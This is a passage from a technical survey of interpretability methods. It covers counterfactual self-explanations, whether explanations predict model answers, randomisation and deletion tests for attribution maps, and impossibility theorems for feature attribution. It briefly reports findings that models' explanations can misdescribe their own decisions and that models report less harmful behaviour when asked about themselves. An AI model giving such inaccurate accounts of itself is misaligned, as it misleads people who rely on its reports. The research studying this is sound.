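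The failures on food recalls had simple causes. The Gemma models often just put asterisks around "salmonella", while Llama 3 8B replaced it with "e. coli", which belongs to the same class. Randl and colleagues suggest naming the target class in the request.

Models probably succeed on film reviews because general knowledge of language is enough. Any competent writer knows that replacing praise with criticism will reverse the sentiment, and most classifiers will change their label accordingly. General knowledge does not reveal the exact size at which a particular model starts to value a house above $1.5 million, because that threshold is specific to the model. In mathematics problems, an edit can also fail because the model miscalculates, even when it understands the task.

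The measures of edit size also differ. Similarity and edit distance show how much of the text stayed the same, but not whether a smaller edit would have worked. In Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' tests on film reviews, valid edits changed 42–80% of the text on average, depending on the model. Models with high validity there may therefore have changed more text than necessary, as Mayne and colleagues found in their own study.

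Randl and colleagues still regard self-generated counterfactuals as a promising alternative to SHAP and LIME, provided that users check every edit by running the model. This check removes invalid edits but not needlessly large ones. It also makes the model's self-knowledge irrelevant, because the model then only proposes edits for others to test, like the editor in MiCE.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* examined ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. The models labelled film reviews and decided whether one sentence follows from another. Larger models produced valid edits much more often, with validity rising by about 12 percentage points for each doubling in size (a correlation of 0.87 with size). Their edits also fell more often on words that people had marked as evidence for the label (a correlation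 of 0.78 with size).

Mayne and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's general ability and its performance, but their smallest model had 27 billion parameters. Size may therefore matter most among small models, though even there a larger model isn't always better. In tests by Dehghanighobadi and colleagues, the larger Llama model did better than the smaller one on all six datasets, but the validity of Gemma 2's edits on sentence inference fell from 91% with 9 billion parameters to 23% with 27 billion.

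The ten-model study also tested a prompt that asked the model to name the decisive words first and then edit only those. The edits were smaller and matched the human annotations better, but they changed the model's answer less often. This is the same conflict between minimality and validity, and it shows that a prompt can make explanations look more sensible while making them less faithful.

### Predicting answers to related inputs

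Most explanations that models give are reasons rather than edits to the input. Counterfactuals can also test whether such a reason lets a reader predict the model's answers to related inputs. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, call this property counterfactual simulatability.

GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because pork is not commonly eaten in Morocco. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly was not hard to find. The explanation was sensible but did not accurately describe how the model answers such questions.

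To measure this, Chen and colleagues had language models write related questions for each explanation. Readers marked the answer that the explanation implied, or marked that it implied none. With C* for the questions that had an implied answer, the two measures are

precision = share of C* on which the model gives the implied answer

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of questions in C*

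An explanation with high generality covers a wide variety of questions. For example, "Humans do not eat meat" has higher generality than "Muslims do not eat pork".

On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81–84% for GPT-4. Precision was similar whether the model wrote its reasoning before or after the answer. As a check on the method, Chen and colleagues made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83% to 38%.

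An explanation's precision had almost no correlation (about 0.02) with how plausible people found it. Training models to give explanations that people like may therefore not make the explanations more accurate.

Precision alone doesn't show how much the explanation contributed, because a reader may be able to guess the model's answer without it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore compare predictions made with and without the explanation:

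normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it removes 9 of the 30 points of error, a gain of 30%.

The study tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on decisions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Five other language models then predicted each model's decisions on related inputs, which were real records that differed from the original in at most two attributes. Every model's explanations improved the predictions, by 11% to 37%, but 5–15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 cited a principle of not intervening when it let a car drive on and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, but it chose to swerve when the sexes were swapped.

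People may benefit less than these predictors. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers. With the model's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Accuracy rose most, by 6 percentage points, on test questions that added relevant facts, and fell slightly on those written by GPT-3.5.

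### Self-knowledge in newer models

The edit tests used models released in 2025 or earlier, so their figures may not hold for current models. Studies of newer models measure related abilities, which are relevant to weak self-prediction, the suspected cause.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The gain from explanations fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points; for GPT-5 models, it fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. Models therefore seem to have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack, but around nine-tenths of the benefit came from reasons that another model could also give.

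Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found no such advantage when they asked models how often they would behave in certain ways, such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objects. Their models included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Even when the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions had an average correlation of only 0.24 with their measured behaviour. Asking the same question about capable AI agents in general gave 0.28, and averaging what other models predicted about themselves gave 0.35. Frontier models were no better than small ones at describing themselves. The one consistent effect of asking about "you" was that models reported less harmful behaviour.

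One study tests whether a model can explain a decision it just made and apply the reason to a nearly identical case, which is easier than estimating its behaviour across many situations, as the other study requires. Neither tests whether a model can find its nearest decision boundary, so newer models may do better at that than the 2025 figures suggest. But the results give little reason to trust a model's proposed edit without checking it.

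Researchers are also trying to train models directly to predict their own behaviour. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) trains models to say how their answer would change if a cue, such as a hint, were removed from the prompt. This training can alter the behaviour being described. Blandfort and Pawar found that a model trained on a record of its own behaviour partly described how it behaved before the training. *Introspective Coupling* reports a more encouraging result, in which explanations followed the model's changed behaviour even though the training examples described the original model.

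*Would this change your answer?* (2026) trains models on similar yes-or-no predictions, but points out that these have no practical use in themselves, since one can simply run the model on the changed input. It therefore also trains models to give open-ended explanations, which could alert readers to causes they had not thought to test.

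## Testing whether an attribution follows the model

Anyone can test a counterfactual explanation by running the model on the proposed edit. An attribution is harder to test, because a score of 0.8 for "superb" doesn't predict a particular output for a particular input. Researchers therefore test attributions indirectly, by randomising the model's weights, deleting the tokens with the highest scores, or training models on data in which they know what determines the label.

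### Replacing the weights with random numbers

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, started from a minimum requirement: if a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when the learned weights are gone. An edge detector doesn't meet this requirement. It traces the outlines in a photograph without using any network, yet its output closely resembles some saliency maps. They proposed two checks:

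- **Model randomisation.** Replace the weights with random values, starting at the output layer and working down to the input. After each step, compute the map again and compare it with the original.
- **Data randomisation.** Train a second network on the same images with shuffled labels. It can memorise the training images but does no better than chance on new ones. Compare its maps with those of the normal network.

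Adebayo and colleagues ran these checks on image classifiers that were not transformers. The plain gradient changed substantially in both checks. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values at certain points in the backward pass, produced almost the same map even when every weight was random. They concluded that guided backpropagation can't help anyone debug a model.

Integrated gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results. In the attribution map for one photograph, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of the network had been randomized. The absolute scores stayed correlated with the originals, but the correlation between the signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Both methods multiply a gradient by the input, so with a black baseline a black pixel gets a score of zero whatever the weights are. On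 text, the same multiplication can favour tokens with long embedding vectors.

The check should also expose scores that depend mainly on a token's position. In tests by Jin and colleagues, attention flow ranked tokens almost exactly from first to last, and it would probably rank them in much the same order with random weights.

### Objections to the randomisation checks

A saliency method that works can still produce similar maps for a trained network and a random one. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is usually the only object in its image. A random network may already respond to the digit's strokes, and a correct map of the trained network highlights the same strokes.

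Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, a network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, they added rectangles or circles to images of digits, then trained one network to identify the added shape and another to identify the digit. They also joined pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to label the pair by the espresso alone.

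Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object with the trained networks but both photographs with a random network, so it passed the check, as did the plain gradient. Yona and Greenfeld still accept that an explanation must depend on the model, but they doubt that this requirement is strong enough to show which method is better. Their evidence is a set of example maps from two methods on a few artificial tasks, so it doesn't show that guided backpropagation is reliable in general.

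Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the checks can favour the wrong methods. They replaced regions of images with blurred copies and measured how the output changed. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better on this test than the gradient, gradient × input or integrated gradients, but did worse when the weights were randomised.

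Part of the conflict comes from the way researchers compare maps. A common measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares matching patches of two maps A and B. One of its factors is

(2 · Cov(A, B) + C) / (Var(A) + Var(B) + C)

where C is a small constant. If a method outputs new random noise for every network, the covariance is about zero and the maps count as very different. The method passes with an almost perfect score but explains nothing. Gradients in many deep networks resemble noise, which gives them an advantage in this check.

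Randomising from the output downwards also leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the random layers above them can't either, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues observed this when they randomised all but the first 12 layers of an image classifier. LRP still highlighted faces and the outline of a fish, and still ignored water and grass.

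Residual connections make a model less sensitive to the randomisation of a single layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet, the new logits remained clearly correlated with the old ones because the connection carried information around that layer. Transformers have such a connection around every attention block and MLP, so a map that changes little when one block is randomised may be correct.

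### Randomisation results on transformers

In *qZACH-ViT*, Angelakis (2026) used 28 medical images to compare attribution maps of small vision transformers before and after randomising all their weights. One of the attribution methods, RISE, scores patches by randomly masking the image many times and recording the model's output.

| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of top 10% of patches |
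|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.63 | 0.09 | 22.5% |
| Attention rollout | 0.86 | 0.16 | 25.9% |
| Rollout weighted by gradients | 1.00 | −0.13 | 14.1% |
| RISE | 1.00 | −0.08 | 9.6% |

Two unrelated rankings would share about 10% of their top patches. The last two methods' rankings changed almost as much as chance would predict, even though the methods seem to ignore the weights completely when judged by cosine similarity. This happens when a map is nearly uniform. For example, the scores (1.01, 1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00, 1.01) have a cosine similarity of 0.9999, although they rank the patches in opposite orders.

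Integrated gradients changed the most by cosine similarity, but its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.04 with the effects of covering individual patches, compared with 0.20 for gradient-weighted rollout. As in the experiments by Binder and colleagues, a method's sensitivity to the weights didn't predict how well its scores agreed with the effects of interventions on the input.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) examines the map separately from the backward calculation that produces it. The paper describes a backward pass as a probability distribution over routes from the output to the pixels. In a large vision transformer, ViT-B/16, randomising the weights changed these routes about as much as expected from the method's fully random reference. However, the map from one version of LRP still had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the original when signs were ignored. The backward calculation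 depended on the learned weights, but adding up the routes for each pixel removed much of that dependence. The paper still counts this as a failure of the map.

*GeoXplain* (2026) tested maps on the weather model Aurora by randomising the model from the decoder towards the input. The maps weakened along the way but collapsed completely only when randomisation reached the encoder and the component that turns weather data into tokens. This fits the argument that intact lower layers preserve part of a map.

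Papers that propose a new method often apply the check to their own maps. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) both report that their maps change substantially when the weights are random. Passing the check rules out a serious fault but is weak evidence that a map is faithful. Sarpong and Commey note that a method can pass both of the original checks and still be uninformative.

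In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) studied 11 image models, including two vision transformers. Pretraining made the explanations depend more on the learned weights, but didn't consistently make them match the regions people marked as relevant. Agreement with these regions measures plausibility, and a model may rely on something else. The transformer results in this group of studies come from images and weather data, so they may not apply to language models.

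### Deleting the tokens with the highest scores

Deletion tests change the input instead of the model. Much of the evidence for AttnLRP, DeltaTrace and other recent methods comes from these tests. A deletion curve shows how the output changes as tokens are removed in order of their scores, highest first. If the ranking is faithful, the curve should fall quickly. An insertion curve starts from an empty or blurred input and restores the highest-scoring parts first, so a faithful ranking should make it rise quickly.

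ERASER, a benchmark that DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020, made two related measures standard for text. Let r be the set of highest-scoring tokens and p the probability of the model's original answer:

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without r)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(r alone)

Good explanations have high comprehensiveness and sufficiency close to zero. Suppose a classifier gives the review "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive. The probability is 0.25 without "superb" and 0.90 with "superb" alone. The comprehensiveness of "superb" is then 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70, and its sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05.

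The two measures can disagree when words in the input are redundant. If a review calls a film both "superb" and "brilliant", either word alone may be sufficient for the model to predict a positive review. Deleting one of them then has little effect on the prediction, so that word's comprehensiveness is low even though the model uses it.

A more serious problem is that deletion leaves odd fragments, such as a review that consists of the single word "superb". The raw score doesn't separate the effect of missing information from the effect of a strange input. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) reports that Hase and colleagues had already shown in 2021 that ERASER's design has this flaw. Binder and colleagues note that the randomisation checks have a similar problem, because they test methods on implausible models.

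### Retraining the model or replacing the words

To avoid testing a model on inputs unlike its training data, Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") in 2019. The method removes the highest-scoring parts of the inputs and trains a new model on what is left. If the new model is much less accurate, the removed parts carried information about the label.

However, the new model may use different evidence from the original. Suppose many reviews contain both "superb" and a rating of 10/10, and the original model relied only on "superb". If ROAR removes that word, the new model could learn to use the rating instead and be just as accurate. ROAR would then give a poor score to a correct explanation of the original model.

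A more recent method, F-Fidelity, fine-tunes the model on altered inputs instead of training a new one from scratch. Basu and Chakraborty object that this still tests a modified model, but an auditor needs to know about the one in use. The fine-tuning also takes hours for each combination of model and dataset.

Replacing words leaves the model unchanged. An editor such as MiCE can write a fluent alternative, which makes the test similar to a counterfactual explanation. Binder and colleagues similarly used blurred image patches to keep the altered images closer to real ones. The result then depends on the replacement, which can also bring in new evidence. Changing "superb" to "good" tests whether the strength of the praise matters, and changing it to "dull" also tests whether it matters that the word is positive.

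### Controlling how much text remains

Deletion tests usually remove a fixed share of the tokens, such as the top 20%, so they don't account for how much higher one score is than another. The soft test instead uses each token's score as a probability. In the sufficiency version, a token with a score of 0.9 stays in the text 90% of the time and is otherwise replaced with a vector of zeros. In the comprehensiveness version, the same token is replaced 90% of the time. The test then measures how much the next-token distribution changes.

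*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) shows that this comparison can be unfair. Suppose method A gives two tokens scores of 0.9 and 0.5, while method B gives them 0.81 and 0.25. Both methods rank the tokens in the same order, but the test keeps an average of 1.4 tokens for A and 1.06 for B. A can therefore score higher on sufficiency just because more of the text is left.

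To correct this, Huang and Chan raise all of a method's scores to a power α, which they choose so that the average equals a target π:

(1/m) Σ_i s_i^α = π

Here m is the number of tokens. With a target of 0.7, method A needs no change and method B needs α = 0.5, which changes method B's scores to 0.9 and 0.5, so the two methods now get the same result. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets between 0 and 1 and measure the area under the resulting curve.

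They also run the test in two ways. In one, the model recomputes its attention weights from the altered text. In the other, it keeps the weights from the original run, so the test mainly measures the effect of losing the tokens' content. The second version can't detect tokens that matter because they direct attention to other tokens, which is also the main limitation of CP-LRP.

Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, combines gradients with the matches between queries and keys. On Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, it did well on comprehensiveness, but no method was consistently best on sufficiency. The correction equalises the amount of information that remains, but the inputs are still unnatural because a zero vector is unlike the inputs the model was trained on.

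### Comparing explanations with random tokens

Raw deletion scores are also hard to interpret because removing almost any tokens damages the output. ICE, the framework by Basu and Chakraborty, therefore compares each explanation with 50 random sets of the same number of tokens. It keeps the selected tokens, alters all the others and calculates the share of the prediction that survives:

retention = (score with selected tokens − score with empty text) / (original score − score with empty text)

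The win rate is the share of random sets that the explanation beats. A rate of 50% is no better than chance.

In one example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for positive sentiment, and an explanation selects "gorgeous" and "seductive". With the other words deleted, the score is 0.72. Empty text scores 0.50, so the selected words retain (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79 of the original score's margin over empty text. The win rate is 92%. ICE's second version of the test replaces the other words with words from different texts, excluding words that indicate a label. The score then falls to 0.61, retention to 0.39 and the win rate to 68%.

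Basu and Chakraborty tested attention and gradients on seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters and four English datasets. They kept the top 20% of tokens. The choice between deletion and replacement sometimes changed the conclusion completely:

| Model and task | Method | Win rate with deletion | Win rate with replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, sentence inference | Attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
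| Llama 3.2, sentence inference | Gradient | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.2, long film reviews | Attention | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, sentence inference | Attention | 77.3% | 77.5% |

In the first two rows, attention is slightly better than gradients by one test and far worse by the other. In five of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, switching between the tests moved attention across the 55% threshold that Basu and Chakraborty use for positive evidence. Deletion often gave higher win rates on short texts, but replacement usually gave higher rates on long film reviews. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review leaves a severely degraded input, while replacement preserves its length.

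With deletion, 18 of 56 explanations had an average win rate below 50%. Fourteen of these came from gradients, which often gave the highest scores to function words at the start of a sentence. Several of the 18 were just below 50%, such as 49.4% and 49.6%, so it would be too strong to call all 18 "worse than random". Others were clearly bad, such as gradients on GPT-2, which had a win rate of only 29.5% on sentence inference.

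The random comparison can overturn a favourable ERASER result. Basu and Chakraborty applied both frameworks to steps of written reasoning in 120 combinations of model, task and measure. The frameworks disagreed about comprehensiveness in 53 cases, and in 49 of these the result was positive under ERASER but not under ICE. On one set of common-sense questions, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had a comprehensiveness of 0.95 but a win rate of only 19%, meaning that removing random steps had a similar or larger effect in most comparisons.

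Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both versions of the test and trusting a result more when they agree. They checked this advice on cases with an apparently clear answer, including four in which gradients had selected "a" instead of words such as "gorgeous". Both tests gave these explanations a win rate of 0%. But two flawed tests can also agree, and the choice of clear cases depends partly on what looks right to people. In their data on sentence inference, agreement with human annotations barely correlated with the win rate.

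### Planting the right answer in the training data

The planted-shortcut test by Bastings and colleagues avoids deletion. Its test texts contain the same artificial tokens as the training texts, so the model has been trained on similar inputs.

An explanation had to identify something different for each of the three kinds of shortcut: a single token, a token that counted only when a second token was present, or two tokens whose order determined the label. A method could therefore do well on isolated words and still miss words that matter only in combination.

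The best method depended on both the model and the shortcut. The L2 norm of the gradient did very well on BERT, but gradient × input often beat it on the LSTM. So even a test with a known answer can't establish a ranking of methods that holds for all models.

The high scores on BERT seem to conflict with the poor results for gradients in ICE. Some of the difference may come from the models, since the gradient norm also did well on BERT but little better than chance on a small Llama model in the subject–verb test by Arras and colleagues. The evidence also differs, because a planted token is a strong signal in one place, while an ordinary review may spread its evidence over many words and contain signals that cancel one another.

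Researchers can plant a shortcut in a model to test whether a method recovers a known cause. This lets them measure errors without deciding which words ought to matter. However, they have to train a special model, and a good result on that model doesn't guarantee one on the model they want to explain. They also know which tokens to look for, which makes the planted shortcut easier to find than an unexpected one.

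### When two methods disagree

Testing matters more because attribution methods often rank tokens in quite different orders. Basu and Chakraborty describe a sentiment model for which attention highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive", while gradients highlight "a" and "movie". Most readers would trust attention here because its words are more plausible reasons for the prediction, but the model could have learned an odd association with "movie".

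Some disagreements arise because the methods measure different things. In the toy sentiment model, "thin" scored higher by gradient and "superb" scored higher by replacement, and each method measured its own quantity correctly. Changing the baseline of integrated gradients also changes what the scores measure.

In other cases, at least one method is wrong. Gradient × input gives far too small an estimate of how much the toy model's score would fall without the praise, even though the gradient itself is correct. A disagreement is informative when both methods must predict the result of the same intervention, with the same target output and the same replacement.

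Disagreement between tests can be just as hard to resolve. In Angelakis's experiments, a random map scored 0.376 on insertion, where higher is better, and the model's built-in explanation scored 0.364. On deletion, where lower is better, the built-in explanation scored better, at 0.339 to the random map's 0.376. In *Playing the Network Backward*, a new version of LRP placed 71% of its positive attribution inside the marked object, compared with 64% for AttnLRP. But AttnLRP did better when the test altered the highest-scoring pixels. A map concentrated on the object can leave out background that the model uses.

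Agreement between attribution methods doesn't prove that they are faithful to the model. In the shortcut tests on BERT, gradient × input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline agreed in their scores but had the same fault. Comparing each method with an intervention that matters to the user is safer than trusting the result most methods agree on.

### Training models for valid attributions

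Most of these difficulties arise because the model's training didn't prepare it for the interventions in the test. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* proposes changing the training instead. Guide Labs used this approach for Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model whose training makes masks a familiar baseline.

Steerling-8B also has a module between the transformer and the output layer that represents information as a sum of concepts. To train the module, Guide Labs built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used them to label over a trillion tokens of text. A second part of the module carries information that the labelled concepts don't cover. Because the contributions are added, they account exactly for each logit, and a user can strengthen or suppress a concept directly.

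The exact sum covers only the last step of the computation and doesn't explain how the transformer layers detect which concepts are present. A concept's label also may not describe everything the model uses the concept for. Masking makes inputs with removed tokens less unusual for the model, but a particular combination of visible words can still be unusual.

Guide Labs reports that the model's average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power for training. The concept module makes up 4% of its parameters. Guide Labs has an interest in these results because it built the model and chose the measures of interpretability. Adebayo, who led the 2018 work on randomisation checks, co-wrote the paper. The approach requires control over training, so it can't make attributions more reliable for a model that someone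 else has already trained.

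## What an attribution score cannot tell about a model's behaviour

An attribution method can satisfy every axiom behind integrated gradients and still leave open what the model will do if an input changes. A function of one variable is enough to show this:

f(x) = 2x − x²

With an input of x = 1.5 and a baseline of 0, integrated gradients gives x a score of +0.75, because the output rises from 0 at the baseline to 0.75 at the input. But the output peaks at x = 1 and is already falling at 1.5. At x = 1.6 it is 0.64. For every input between 1 and 2, the score is positive even though raising x lowers the output, so a user could easily misread its sign.

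The function g(x) = 0.5x also has an output of 0.75 and a score of +0.75 at x = 1.5, but increasing x raises g's output. Someone who sees only the score can't tell which of the two functions produced it.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (2024; preprint 2022) that this problem affects a large group of methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP.

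### The theorem and its proof

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Completeness is the axiom that integrated gradients satisfies, except that the output at the baseline can now be an average over many baseline inputs X:

Σ_j score_j = f(x) − E[f(X)]

Linearity matters here for models that are sums of separate functions, one for each input, so that f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d). Each input's score must then depend only on its own function. For such models, the two properties together fix every score:

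score_j = f_j(x_j) − E[f_j(X_j)]

The theorem also assumes that the class of possible models includes functions that behave one way near the input and another way further away, which is easily true of neural networks. And it assumes that some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about.

Suppose the user wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise an applicant's credit score. A test takes the attribution scores and answers yes or no. Its sensitivity (in the statistical sense, unrelated to the axiom of that name) is the probability of answering yes when yes is correct. Its specificity is the probability of answering no when no is correct. Both are measured on the model for which the test does worst. The theorem states that

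specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A weighted coin that comes up "yes" 70% of the time, regardless of the model, does equally well, with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3.

The proof constructs two models that the test can't tell apart:

1. Choose a function f_j that rises near the applicant's income.
2. Further away, where the baseline lies, raise or lower the function until the score equals a chosen number, say 0.75.
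3. Construct a second function that falls near the applicant's income, and adjust it in the same way until its score is also 0.75.
4. Leave the functions for all other inputs the same. Both models now have identical scores, so the test must say yes with the same probability q for both.

The test's sensitivity can't exceed q, because the correct answer for the first model is yes. Its specificity can't exceed 1 − q, because the correct answer for the second is no. These limits hold however the test interprets the scores, since both models have the same scores.

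The theorem applies to two common uses of attributions. In recourse, a person wants to know which change would improve a decision. In the search for spurious features, a developer wants to know whether the model responds to something it should ignore. A score of zero doesn't show that the model ignores a feature. At x = 2, the function 2x − x² has an output and a score of 0, but its slope is −2.

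Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained on tables and on images. Integrated gradients and SHAP often did little better than guessing. Plain gradients, which are not complete, sometimes did better. In the example, the gradient at x = 1.5 is −1, which correctly shows that a small increase lowers the output. This advantage holds only for small changes and disappears for a saturated word such as "superb" in the toy sentiment model.

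### Does the theorem apply to language models?

The theorem describes the worst case over a class of models, so the scores for a particular trained network can still be informative if more is known about that network. For example, a developer who knows that the output can only rise as income rises can rule out the case where income gets a positive score but raising it lowers the output. Without such knowledge, a good result on one network doesn't guarantee a good result on another. The experiments included no transformers, so they don't show how often the problem occurs in language models.

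The same ambiguity exists for text, although tokens are discrete and a question about a slightly higher x has no direct equivalent. Suppose two additive models both give "superb" a value of 2 and the mask token a value of 0. With the mask as the baseline, "superb" scores 2 in both. But one model gives "good" a value of 1.5 and the other gives it −1. The score correctly predicts the effect of replacing "superb" with the mask, but gives no information about the effect of replacing it with "good".

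One could object that transformers can't represent the additive models in the proof. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) proves this for transformers with one layer and no positional information. An attention head takes a weighted average, so "superb superb superb" produces the same output as "superb" alone. In an additive model, each repetition would raise the score.

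However, their proof compares texts of different lengths. If masks replace missing words so the text always has n tokens, a head with equal attention weights outputs the sum of the value vectors divided by n. This output is additive, so the counterexamples are still possible.

Leemann and colleagues draw a further conclusion from their result, which is that a single score can't describe a token's role in a transformer. They propose two. A token's value is its effect on its own, and its importance determines its weight when other tokens are present:

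output = Σ_i softmax(importance)_i · value_i

If "superb" has a value of 3 and "thin" a value of −1, the output is 1 when both words have equal importance. Raising the importance of "superb" by 1 increases the output to 1.92, although neither value has changed.

Some transformers fall outside the theorem because integrated gradients isn't complete on them. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, studied OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few of its many feed-forward blocks. The choice of blocks can change abruptly along the path from the baseline, and gradients don't capture these jumps. With 50 points on the path, the median gap between the sum of the attributions and the change in output was 121% of that change. With 200 points it was still 47%, and holding the choice of blocks fixed reduced that to 17%.

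The rankings were still useful. They beat random rankings for 91% of target tokens in a deletion test and 78% in an insertion test, and their performance was only weakly related to the size of the gap. These results don't contradict the theorem, because the tests measured the effects of removing and restoring tokens in one model, while the theorem concerns guarantees for a whole class of models.

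### The corrected LRP rules

The corrected versions of LRP don't meet the theorem's conditions exactly. As Sarpong and Commey describe, LRP starts from the output f(x), so its scores should add up to f(x) instead of the difference between f(x) and the output at a baseline. The two totals are equal only if the baseline output is zero. On a real transformer, the token scores may not add up to f(x) either, since standard rules leave out biases and positional embeddings, as *Revisiting LRP* notes.

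Linearity is harder to judge because it is a condition on the function a model computes. LRP scores also depend on how the network computes that function, as You and colleagues prove for the rules that handle products. Applying the rules to the opening example at x = 1.5 shows how much this can matter:

| How the network computes 2x − x² | Rule for products | Score for x |
|---|---|---|
| 2x − x · x | Equal shares, as in AttnLRP | +0.75 |
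| x · (2 − x) | Equal shares, as in AttnLRP | −0.75 |
| x · (2 − x) | Second factor constant, as CP-LRP treats attention weights | +0.75 |

In the second row, the constant 2 receives the remaining 1.50, so the total is still 0.75. That row has the correct sign for a small increase in x, but only because of the form in which the network implements the formula. A method the theorem does not cover can therefore be just as ambiguous as one it does. Confidence in AttnLRP or CP-LRP has to come from tests on the model being explained.

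### Shifting the input without changing the predictions

Scores can also change when the predictions don't. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) trained a network to recognise handwritten digits from pixel values between 0 and 1. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and made a second network for the shifted images, adjusting the biases in the first layer to compensate. The second network had the same weights and made the same predictions.

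The two networks had identical plain gradients, but gradient × input, LRP and integrated gradients with a zero baseline produced different maps for each network. The brightest pixels have a value of 0 under the second encoding, so gradient × input always gives them a score of zero.

Using a black image as the baseline solved the problem when Kindermans and colleagues added the same number to every pixel, because black shifted by the same amount. It failed when they added a checkerboard pattern instead. SmoothGrad behaved like whichever method it averaged. People can also make explanations misleading on purpose.

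A token's gradient × input score can change even when the model's outputs do not. Transformers such as BERT and GPT-2 add a learned position vector to each token's embedding. If a developer adds a constant vector c to every token embedding and subtracts c from every position vector, the sums stay the same, and so does every output. But for a token with embedding (2, 1) and gradient (3, −4), setting c = (1, 2) changes gradient × input on the token embedding from 2 to −3. The L2 norm of the gradient stays 5.

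Computing the score from the sum of the two vectors would avoid this particular change. More generally, a zero embedding has no fixed meaning, so a score measured against it can depend on an arbitrary choice of origin.

### Correlated features and retrained models

Another limit appears when a developer retrains a model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) considers three properties of a feature ranking. A ranking is faithful if it follows the model's attribution scores, stable if it stays the same for every retrained model, and complete if it orders every pair of features. In the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, "complete" has a different meaning, which concerns the sum of the scores.

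No ranking of features can be complete, stable and faithful to every model's scores if training can produce two models that rank a pair of features in opposite orders. Suppose one model gives income a higher score than debt, and another does the reverse. A complete ranking must put either income or debt first, and a stable ranking must keep that order for both models. A ranking that does both therefore contradicts one model's scores.

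Two strongly correlated features often create this situation, because a model can rely on either. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies each logical step. The check covers the deduction, but experiments are needed to measure how often real models disagree.

In a breast cancer dataset, two measurements of tumour size had a correlation of 0.98, yet their order by SHAP score differed in 48% of comparisons between retrained tree-based models. Small neural networks were less stable overall, with 87% of feature pairs changing order in more than 10% of comparisons. Only 11% of pairs were this unstable when SHAP was computed repeatedly for a single network, so most of the instability came from differences between the networks rather than from SHAP's random sampling.

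The evidence from transformers is more limited. Caraker and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT five times on film reviews and ranked tokens by the attention they received. The order was unstable for 14.5% of adjacent pairs, including "not" and "bad". With only five models, a pair counts as unstable even if just one model orders it differently from the rest. Caraker and colleagues call the result preliminary and don't claim that their theorem formally extends to attention.

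One recommendation is to average scores over many retrained models and report a tie when two features are indistinguishable. This took many models on the breast cancer data, where the order of the two size measurements still differed in 45% of comparisons between averages of 10 models and in 30% with 25 models. The order never differed with 50 models, but the study had trained only 50 in total, so the averages may all have come from the same set.

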